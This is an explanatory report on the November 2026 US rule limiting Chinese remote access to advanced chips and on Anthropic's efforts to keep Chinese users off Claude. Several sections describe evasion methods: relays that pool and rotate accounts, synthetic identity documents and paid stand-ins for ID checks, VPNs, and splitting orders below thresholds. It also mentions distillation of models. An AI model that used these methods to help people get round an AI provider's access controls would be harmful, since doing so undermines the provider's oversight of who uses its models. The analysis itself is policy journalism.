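In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, it set conditions for licensing exports of some advanced chips to China. For example, a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The Federal Register notice (2026) also required applicants to list remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. A buyer in China thus had to disclose these users, but a data centre in Malaysia that needed no licence did not.

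### The Megaspeed affair

In late 2026, the most prominent smuggling suspicions concerned Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that US officials suspect it of also diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself.

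The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it would not sell to, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, both departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which suggests that prosecutors had not yet charged the company.

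The suspected route resembles the rerouting of Western electronics to Russia. Singapore said it had investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia and possibly on to another destination. Malaysia is investigating whether companies re-exported chips from its territory.

Published dollar figures differ. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* linked her to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The larger figure may include chips that never served Chinese customers. Neither figure shows how many chips physically entered China,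 which matters legally because running programs for a Chinese customer on a chip that stayed in Malaysia could have been lawful, unless Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. The affair also led to a dispute within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the delay had little to do with difficulty identifying the customer. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year earlier.

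### Why renting was not an export

Export law developed around goods that cross borders. In January 2009, BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity over the internet is not exporting, and it repeated this view in 2014. The chip does not move, and the operator keeps possession of it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that until November 2026 data centres could give remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips would have required a licence.

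A Chinese laboratory could therefore upload its training data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there for several weeks, and download the finished model's parameters. The model would be much the same as one trained on smuggled chips, and the laboratory would avoid the smuggler's mark-up and the risk of customs seizing the shipment. The main disadvantages were that it had to send its data abroad and depend on an operator that could cut it off.

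A Chinese company that rents chips abroad depends on their operator, which gives a government an opportunity to intervene. If the company rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia, the operator can end its access the same day, although it can't take back a model that the company has already downloaded. If the chips were instead smuggled to Hangzhou, the United States could do almost nothing about them, even if it discovered them.

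### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds conditions to chip exports instead of regulating rental directly. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide each application case by case, so the rule does not ban rental outright.

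A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work and data over a network as a single system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator therefore can't escape the rule just by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

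The licence requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit. The owner or operator must then get the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS can treat the change in customers as a transfer because, in US export law, the term covers a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as well as a change of hands.

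Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that expects to buy new chips every year or two, but it would matter less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia would still need a licence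 to provide more than 12 million units to Chinese companies.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping company can presumably keep renting chips abroad to recommend products, but somebody has to check that it isn't also using them to train a language model. The operator may struggle to tell from outside, since both jobs can run on the same chips.

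BIS attributed the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The stated purpose in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.)

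The rule could increase smuggling, because Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will still want computing power, and some may pay more for smuggled chips. The licences for the five countries should make smuggling harder, because they cover the suspected Megaspeed route. In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, so there was no useful evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

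### What 12 million units of computing power can do

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's maximum speed. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to 15,800 each. The limit in the new rule is therefore about 760 of these chips:

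12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

With a newer chip that is three times as fast, the limit would be about 250.

This is a small cluster for frontier AI. If 760 such chips ran continuously at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's parameters. A Chinese company that stays under the limit could still adapt existing models, run experiments or train small models.

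The Biden administration was more relaxed about small quantities for buyers not headquartered in China. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that would have let exporters send any one such buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, on the grounds that such amounts posed no significant security risk. The limit applied to chips delivered rather than chips in use.

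A company might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them "linked". This would work better for running many copies of a finished model, since each copy can run independently.

### Whether requests to a hosted model count

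When a company in Shanghai sends a question to a model in a data centre, it uses that data centre's chips for a few seconds. BIS's summary of the new control refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a covered company. The summary does not mention requests to hosted models, but read literally, those words could include a company that buys answers from a model without renting chips. BIS also says that it wants to prevent the use of this computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and answering a request requires running the model.

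There are better reasons to think that ordinary requests fall outside the rule. Unlike someone who rents chips, a customer of a hosted model can't decide what program the chips run and can only send the model text. BIS has also long held that foreigners who use software on an American server don't receive an export, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley Rein thinks the new rule narrows this position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

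The new licence requirement concerns chips in foreign data centres. If Anthropic runs Claude in Virginia to answer a question from Shanghai, nobody has exported a chip, so the requirement doesn't seem to apply. It could matter if a provider runs its model on chips in Singapore.

Even there, small customers would fall below the limit. If one chip can handle 100 requests at once, a company would need 76,000 requests in progress to keep 760 chips busy. A large relay or a popular Chinese app might reach that number, but a law firm in Shanghai would not. However, BIS could add up the usage of all the Chinese companies that use the same data centre, in which case many small customers might together exceed the limit. A provider with a lot of Chinese business in Singapore would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the narrower reading.

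The rule also removed ECCN 4E091, the export-control category for AI model weights (parameters). The AI Diffusion Rule had created the category to require licences for exports of the most heavily trained closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so removing the category changed little in practice. But BIS now has a detailed rule about who may rent 760 chips and no longer has a dedicated category for the weights that a frontier developer produces with many thousands of chips.

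Removing the category does not settle whether requests to a hosted model are exports, because the customer never receives the weights. The government also has other powers over hosted models, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, and the company's own terms still apply.

### Legal objections and the Remote Access Security Act

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "significant but contestable". Operators have reason to contest any suggestion that this business was already illegal, because BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. An operator that relied on this advice could be investigated for something it reasonably believed was lawful.

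Morrison Foerster also considers the 12 million limit and the way BIS adds up linked data centres key issues for companies to raise with BIS. Depending on how BIS reads "linked", a cloud company with sites in six countries might have to count its Chinese customers at all of them together. The firm suggests that such companies consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from the rest.

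Companies had no formal opportunity to comment before the rule took effect. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which applies immediately and can change later, and cited a 2018 export-control law as its authority for skipping the usual consultation. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

It is less clear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access explicitly. He told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to it. An operator could cite his statement against the rule, arguing that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power. BIS can reply that it has always controlled what happens to American chips, and that conditions on their use are part of that control. This reply seems fairly strong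 for new shipments, but weaker for a chip that has been lawfully in Malaysia for two years, when only its user changes.

The bill had passed the House by mid-November 2026 but had not become law. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the new rule as an important step. But another administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, as the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule illustrates.

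### Where a company is based and where a user is

The new rule depends on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is, while a supported-region list depends mainly on where the user is, so the two can give opposite results for the same person.

| Customer | Headquarters test | Location test |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's staff in Hangzhou | restricted | restricted |
| The same company's subsidiary in Singapore | restricted | allowed |
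| French company's engineers in Shanghai | allowed | restricted |
| Student in Chengdu with a personal account | allowed, since there is no company to check | restricted |
| Singaporean reseller with Chinese corporate customers | restricted only if someone checks the reseller's customers | allowed |

The headquarters test is better than a location test for keeping computing power from Chinese AI laboratories, because a laboratory can open an office in Singapore much more easily than it can change who owns it. But a start-up whose founders move its parent company and senior managers to Singapore may pass the headquarters test while most of its engineers remain in Beijing. A location test would still cover those engineers.

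The two tests also require different records. For a location test, a provider needs connection logs, payment details and perhaps identity documents, and it has to keep checking them because a user can cross a border overnight. A headquarters test requires company registers, shareholder lists and ownership charts. These change less often and reveal less about individual employees, but they can be hard to get when owners hide their stakes. BIS expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control, so a certificate with a Singapore address won't be enough.

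A data centre can more easily afford to investigate its customers than a model provider can. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, renting 760 of them for a year costs about $13 million. An operator can reasonably pay a lawyer to investigate a customer that spends this much, but a model provider can't do the same for every small company that spends $200 a month.

Splitting up an order would make the investigation harder. Suppose a Chinese laboratory sets up ten companies in Singapore, and each rents 200 chips in the same Malaysian data centre. Together they use 2,000 chips, well above the limit, but the operator sees ten modest local customers unless it discovers that they have the same owner. To find that out, it would have to look for signs of coordination among them, as a model provider does to find a relay.

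OFAC applies strict liability, but the new licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows. US export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. If a well-hidden owner fools an operator that investigated properly, the operator has a better defence than a bank would under OFAC's rules, so it should have less reason to refuse every customer with a Chinese name or investor.

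## Anthropic's restrictions on China, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic applies a location test and an ownership test to its customers. Since 2025 it has asked them for more and more evidence of who they are, because people in China kept gaining access to its models.

### The country block

Anthropic never launched Claude in mainland China. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of the company's account closures, says the public website opened in July 2023 to users in the United States and Britain. Anthropic later added many other countries. To open an account from mainland China, a user needed a network connection, a phone number and a payment method that all appeared foreign.

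That was enough to put off people who were only curious. Anyone who could get all three could sign up, but they might lose the account later. One paying user lost a year-old account in January 2025, opened another with the same connection and card, and lost that one a minute after subscribing. Anthropic then restored the old account on appeal and apologized, and the account worked normally with the same connection and card.

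These stories come from forum posts by people with a grievance, but there are enough of them to suggest that the block hurt determined users mainly by making their access unreliable. A programmer could rely on Claude for months and then lose it in the middle of a project.

Many programmers evidently accepted that risk. Engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED in 2026 that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*).

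### The ownership rule of September 2025

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could try to stay within the location rule by using Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic then excluded any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

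Unlike OFAC's 50 percent rule, this rule also covers control without majority ownership. If a Chinese company owns 45% of a Singapore firm and appoints most of its directors, Anthropic can refuse to serve the firm.

But control is harder to check than ownership, since a shareholder list doesn't always reveal it, and Anthropic's announcement didn't say how the company would check either one. The rule gave Anthropic clear contractual grounds to close a subsidiary's account once it knew who the owner was, but didn't by itself help identify the owner. It was also of little use against employees who signed up as private individuals.

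### Identity checks from April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks".

The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week the checks were announced. He didn't know whether the checks were the reason. By the weekend he had switched to Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI also prohibited customers in China, but he could use Codex without an identity check.

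Anthropic later extended the checks to organisations, which may have to give their legal name, address and registration number. This should help Anthropic enforce the ownership rule, because it can look up the number in a company register. But its help page doesn't include a list of owners among the details it may require, so Anthropic will learn little from the check about a company registered somewhere that keeps owners' names secret.

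People who could not pass a check, or did not want to take one, could still buy an account from someone who had passed. According to TMTPost, sellers on Telegram were soon advertising accounts they said were already verified.

### Who holds the passport scan, and for how long

Persona, a San Francisco company, carries out the checks for Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system converts the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the document. Persona holds the document and the selfie. Anthropic says its staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but that it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them.

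Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page doesn't specify the period. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* pointed out this omission soon after the checks began. At that time, the page included a sentence stating that Persona would delete the data in line with limits Anthropic had set, but the current version omits it. The current version also refers to "fraud prevention partners" where the earlier one named only Persona, so users can't tell how many companies may handle their passport scans.

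How long a company keeps identity documents matters because thieves can steal only what it still holds. In July 2025, an intruder obtained about 13,000 selfies and identity photos from Tea, a dating-advice app for women that required them for registration. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's system and might have seen identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Neither breach involved Persona. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but abandoned the plan after users objected to handing over their documents.

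Most of this risk may fall on people Anthropic does not want to exclude. If the service with 100 million users in the earlier example asked everyone it wrongly flagged to prove their identity, its contractor could hold images of the passports and faces of nearly a million people.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Anthropic also gathered some evidence of location without telling users. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and sends requests to the model. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that, starting with a version released on 2 April 2026, the program ran an extra check when a user's requests went through a proxy. It checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address belonged to a Chinese website or AI laboratory.

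The program then hid the result in the instructions sent with each request to the model. It changed the date format and replaced an apostrophe with a near-identical character. Users would notice nothing, but Anthropic could read the result when the request arrived. Anthropic had disguised the code that did this and didn't mention it in the release notes.

A Reddit user found the check and published a description. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that it was an experiment from March, meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would do so in the next day's release.

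The check transmitted only the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, far less information than a passport scan, and announcing it would have made it nearly useless, because anyone can change the time zone on a computer. But the Reddit user's main objection was about trust. Claude Code can read a programmer's files and run commands, so its users depend on Anthropic to be open about what it does. Hiding even a harmless check in such a program makes it harder for them to believe that the company has hidden nothing else.

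The Reddit user also argued that a skilled evader could easily have avoided the check. If so, it would mostly have caught careless resellers, along with some permitted users. For example, a student who had just moved from Shanghai to Toronto might have connected through her university's proxy before changing her laptop's time zone.

### Ant Group, ByteDance and the cloud companies

In July 2026, the Financial Times described how staff at two large Chinese companies were using Claude. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarizes the report, Ant, the company behind the payment app Alipay, gave its employees corporate accounts. They reached the accounts through Ant's internal network, which is connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, didn't arrange access itself, but five employees told the newspaper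 that it let engineers expense personal subscriptions. The engineers connected through VPNs.

Anthropic would have needed different checks to catch the two groups. Ant's traffic could plausibly have passed any network test as coming from Singapore, but an ownership check on the corporate customer should have exposed Ant's involvement. ByteDance's engineers had personal accounts, so Anthropic had no corporate customer to investigate. An identity check might have shown that an engineer was Chinese, but not who employed or reimbursed them.

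Both practices went on after Anthropic prohibited them, and ByteDance's began only in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic responded to the report by saying it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules. The newspaper also named Microsoft's cloud as one of the routes.

In September, Anthropic reportedly closed many Claude accounts that belonged to Chinese customers of Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* (2026) says sales staff for foreign cloud companies in China had previously found people in Africa, the Americas and elsewhere to help open overseas accounts for these customers. This time, Anthropic looked at where the model was actually being used, regardless of where the account was registered.

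China's work calendar apparently exposed one account registered in Singapore. Sunday 20 September was an official working day in China, to make up for the National Day holiday in early October, but an ordinary Sunday in Singapore.

Leiphone's unnamed sources estimated that the closures could cost the two cloud companies' Chinese divisions several hundred million dollars. If the account is right, relying on cloud companies to check customers has a weakness. They usually know more about the customer than Anthropic does, but their sales staff have a reason to keep the business. At Binance and Exodus, too, employees helped customers get around a restriction their employer was supposed to enforce.

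### From the October closures to the policy of 12 November

At the start of October, users in Hong Kong complained that Anthropic had closed their accounts without warning. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*, described one who had used Claude through a VPN for about six months before Anthropic revoked the account, citing suspicious signals. In Russia, the head of e-commerce at the internet company Yandex also lost access. Anthropic announced no new policy on VPNs. It had never supported Hong Kong or Russia, so it was probably enforcing its existing regional restrictions more strictly.

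On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy that would take effect on 12 November. The list of supported countries stayed the same, and Anthropic called the new regional wording a clarification. Meduza summarised the excluded groups as follows:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees anywhere in the world
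- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

The new wording settles some doubtful cases. The 2025 announcement's example was majority ownership by companies, but the new text also counts ownership by people. It clearly excludes a Singapore start-up majority-owned by two people living in Beijing, as well as a remote worker in Toronto who uses Claude for an employer in Shenzhen. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) notes that the company rule does not depend on employees' citizenship.

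Under the policy, Anthropic still had to find out who its customers were. Two weeks after it took effect, SecurityLab's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026) reported that Chinese sellers were using synthetic documents and recruiting real people to stand in as account holders. North Korean workers had responded similarly to stricter employers. The sellers would be unlikely to pay for stand-ins they didn't need, so the identity checks must have raised the cost of supplying accounts. It is harder to know how much of the increase customers paid.

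### Permitted users who lost their accounts

Anthropic would be applying its policy correctly if it closed the account of a student in Chengdu. Closing the account of a Chinese student in Toronto who has no employer would be a mistake, because the policy doesn't mention nationality. It is often unclear from press reports of angry Chinese users which of these happened.

The clearest apparent mistakes involve Russians. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Anthropic charged him for his subscription and closed his account two days later, immediately after he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar closures. He might still have been excluded if he worked for a Russian company, but nothing in his story suggests that he did. Anthropic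 had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some Chinese passport holders kept their accounts after a check. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. A Chinese passport therefore didn't automatically lead to closure, although it may have counted against users already flagged by other signals. The article doesn't say where these people lived, so some of the closures may have been correct.

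A permitted user who wants to appeal may not know what to disprove. Anthropic told one of the Russians in Georgia that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that its staff had confirmed them, but it did not say what the violations were. If it had said that he appeared to live in Russia, he could have sent a lease or a residence permit.

Some people may also lose accounts because of where they used to live. The earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban. Someone who opened an account in Shanghai and later moved to Toronto would fit that description, even though she could now legitimately open a new one. In 2018, Slack mistakenly closed accounts because of past connections from Iran. Anthropic's page now gives only general reasons for bans.

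### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2024 and both halves of 2025.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
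| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about one ban in 270, but it received only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and 10.6% of those appeals succeeded. If the bans that nobody appealed had been wrong equally often, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes (10.6% of 11.4 million). This estimate is almost certainly too high, because spammers and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Even so, the success rate of appeals roughly tripled as the number of bans grew, which suggests that Anthropic had become less accurate or more willing to admit mistakes.

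A successful appeal doesn't prove that the user was allowed access. TMTPost found that Chinese forum users were sharing template appeal letters as early as August 2024, and that one of them recovered an account with one.

The totals count accounts rather than people and cover every kind of violation, including fraud and spam. Anthropic doesn't divide them by reason or country, so they can't show how many people in China it removed or how many Chinese people abroad it removed by mistake. The first two reports mentioned only the usage policy as a ground for enforcement, while the later ones added the supported-regions policy and the terms of service, so part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of ban. The latest figures stop in June 2026, before the closures of that autumn. By 12 November, Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or for the accounts it closed after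 them.

### How much use still comes from China

Singapore's use of Claude is high for its population. People often take this as a sign that some of it comes from China, and Ant's accounts are one example of how that could happen. But Singapore is rich, well educated and largely English-speaking, and it has many software and finance companies, all of which would raise its use anyway. Multinational firms also run their Asian operations from there, and some send other offices' traffic through Singapore.

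In a small country, a few outside users can also greatly raise the figure for use per person. Singapore has about 6 million residents. If 60,000 people in China used Claude through Singapore, they would add one user for every 100 residents, but they would be fewer than one in 20,000 people in China. High use in Singapore is therefore compatible with a block that keeps out almost everybody in China.

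Anthropic could learn more from the timing of Singapore's traffic than from its total. If much of the traffic came from China, it should fall during China's week-long holiday in early October, when Singapore is at work, and rise on the Sundays when people work in China but not in Singapore. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the daily figures.

Anthropic's share prospectus gives a rough upper limit on its revenue from Chinese users. TMTPost reports that 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. With revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. TMTPost assumes that Chinese users supplied a considerable part of it, but the figure covers every kind of violation worldwide. It also excludes violators Anthropic hasn't caught, so the true total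 for China could in principle be higher.

The prospectus may partly explain why Anthropic became stricter that autumn. Kommersant reported that the company linked the changes to its upcoming stock-market listing and to the need to remove revenue from customers who broke its regional rules. Investors would reasonably discount revenue that Anthropic's own policy required it to give up.

### OpenAI and Google

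OpenAI and Google leave China off their lists too, but Anthropic says it is the only frontier company with an ownership rule. Anthropic appears to enforce its list more strictly than OpenAI does. WIRED found that people in China could generally keep using ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method, while Claude users who took the same precautions still reported losing their accounts.

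OpenAI has been stricter in some ways. It blocked API traffic from China in 2024, and in November 2026 it began reviewing outside services that resell direct access to its models. There is less public evidence about how Google treats customers who evade its list.

### Are residents being punished for their government?

Anthropic says it excludes Chinese companies because the Chinese state can compel them to share data or help its intelligence services. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said he worries about powerful AI being used for mass surveillance. One objection is that people in China did not choose the laws that make their employers untrustworthy, and most of them want Claude for ordinary work.

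In February 2025, according to TMTPost, an interviewer asked Amodei how Anthropic could want AI to benefit all of humanity while supporting limits on a country with about a sixth of the world's people. Amodei saw no contradiction. He said companies could offer China AI services through an API for work such as drug research and energy production, while restricting military and other dangerous uses.

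Anthropic's policy excludes a cancer researcher in Shanghai along with a weapons laboratory. Unlike a chip exporter, Anthropic sees every request, so it could in principle serve the researcher and refuse the laboratory. But this would work only if the company could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A request to fix software may look the same whether the software runs a hospital or a drone, and distillation can consist of thousands of ordinary questions. The researcher could also pass the account on to someone else, voluntarily or under pressure.

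These are good reasons for caution with large customers, but weaker ones for caution with a student on a low usage limit, who couldn't supply much text for distillation and has little to share with an intelligence service. Yet the country block probably works best against people like that student, who can't afford to lose a paid account or hire someone to pass an identity check. Ant, which could give its staff accounts through a foreign subsidiary, is much closer to the kind of customer Anthropic said it was worried about.

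## Resale of model access in China and the distillation campaigns

A programmer in Hangzhou whose employer has no office in Singapore can still use Claude by paying a relay, known in China as a transfer station. She pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and doesn't need a VPN or a foreign bank card, because the relay supplies the account. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that relays usually charge far less than Anthropic does.

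These businesses make little effort to hide. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to American models. According to Qian, the customers include professors, students, programmers, companies and hobbyists, as well as smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Some are AI laboratories that want the models' answers for distillation, and those are the users Anthropic most wants to stop.

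### Suppliers, relays and customers

Few people in this trade do more than one or two jobs. Account suppliers register accounts in bulk or buy them from others. Other specialists sell the foreign phone numbers, payment cards and network connections that make the accounts look as if they belong to users abroad. Still others study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. Some suppliers send agents to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit stand-ins to pass identity checks. Qian compares this with an earlier black market in iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project, where scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

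The relay operator pools these accounts, and his software spreads customers' requests across them, bills each customer and switches to another account when Anthropic closes one. In TMTPost's August 2026 column *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an operator called A Ze said that starting a relay takes about 2,000 yuan (under $300) and half a day. Another operator, who called himself Guapi, took in 3,000 yuan in his first month and more than 50,000 in his third. He quit his job, rented an office and hired a customer-service assistant.

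Markovic (2026), writing for the news site Help Net Security, reports that the page for one popular relay program lists 26 commercial sponsors, which give a rough picture of the suppliers. Fifteen sell access to models, seven sell residential proxies and two sell accounts. Some payments are made in cryptocurrency, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), though Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for tracing such payments.

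If Anthropic closes one account, the relay moves its customers to another. If a whole relay shuts down, its customers may lose the money they paid in advance, but they still want Claude and suppliers still have accounts to sell. Qian says a replacement relay can start within hours.

Bans still cost relays money. If an account costs *c*, lasts *T* days and serves *n* customers, each customer has to cover *c*/(*nT*) a day. Suppose a relay pays $200 for a month's subscription and $30 for a borrowed identity, and shares the account among 20 people. If the account survives the month, each person's share is about $11.50. If Anthropic closes every account after three days and refunds nothing, each share rises to about $115 a month, more than half the price of an individual subscription. A provider therefore raises relays' costs more by closing accounts quickly than by closing many of them late.

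### The scan that found 80,000 relays

In September 2026 the internet security company Team Cymru published the largest count of relays so far. Markovic reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 different networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so removing every relay from the largest host would have left nearly nine in ten in place.

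These figures are counts of servers, not businesses. One operator may run several servers, and Qian notes that some programmers build a private relay to avoid trusting a stranger with their data. The sevenfold rise to 80,000 in a few weeks may only reflect the researchers finding more servers that already existed, so it doesn't show that the trade grew that fast.

The scan may also have missed a large part of the market. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two programs by the same developer. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 resale services and found that 11 relied mainly on a different family of programs. Either the market had changed since that study, or Team Cymru mostly detected the software it was looking for.

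Team Cymru also measured traffic at a group of 304 relays hosted by a few companies in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to these relays and downloaded more than seven. That is roughly 440 megabytes uploaded per address per day. This is far more than a person would type, but an address can belong to a whole office, and programming tools often send entire files and resend the earlier conversation with each request.

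Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the prompts or answers to tell whether anyone was distilling Claude. The ratio is weak evidence of distillation, because a laboratory that wants training data mainly wants long answers. Ordinary programming could also produce heavy uploads and small downloads, for example when a programmer asks Claude to change three lines in a large project.

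The 81 gigabytes are also less than 1% of what customers uploaded to the 304 relays. The other relays may have reached Claude through a cloud company or another reseller, or sent their customers' requests to a different model. The traffic shows that many people in China use relays, but not how much of that use reaches Anthropic.

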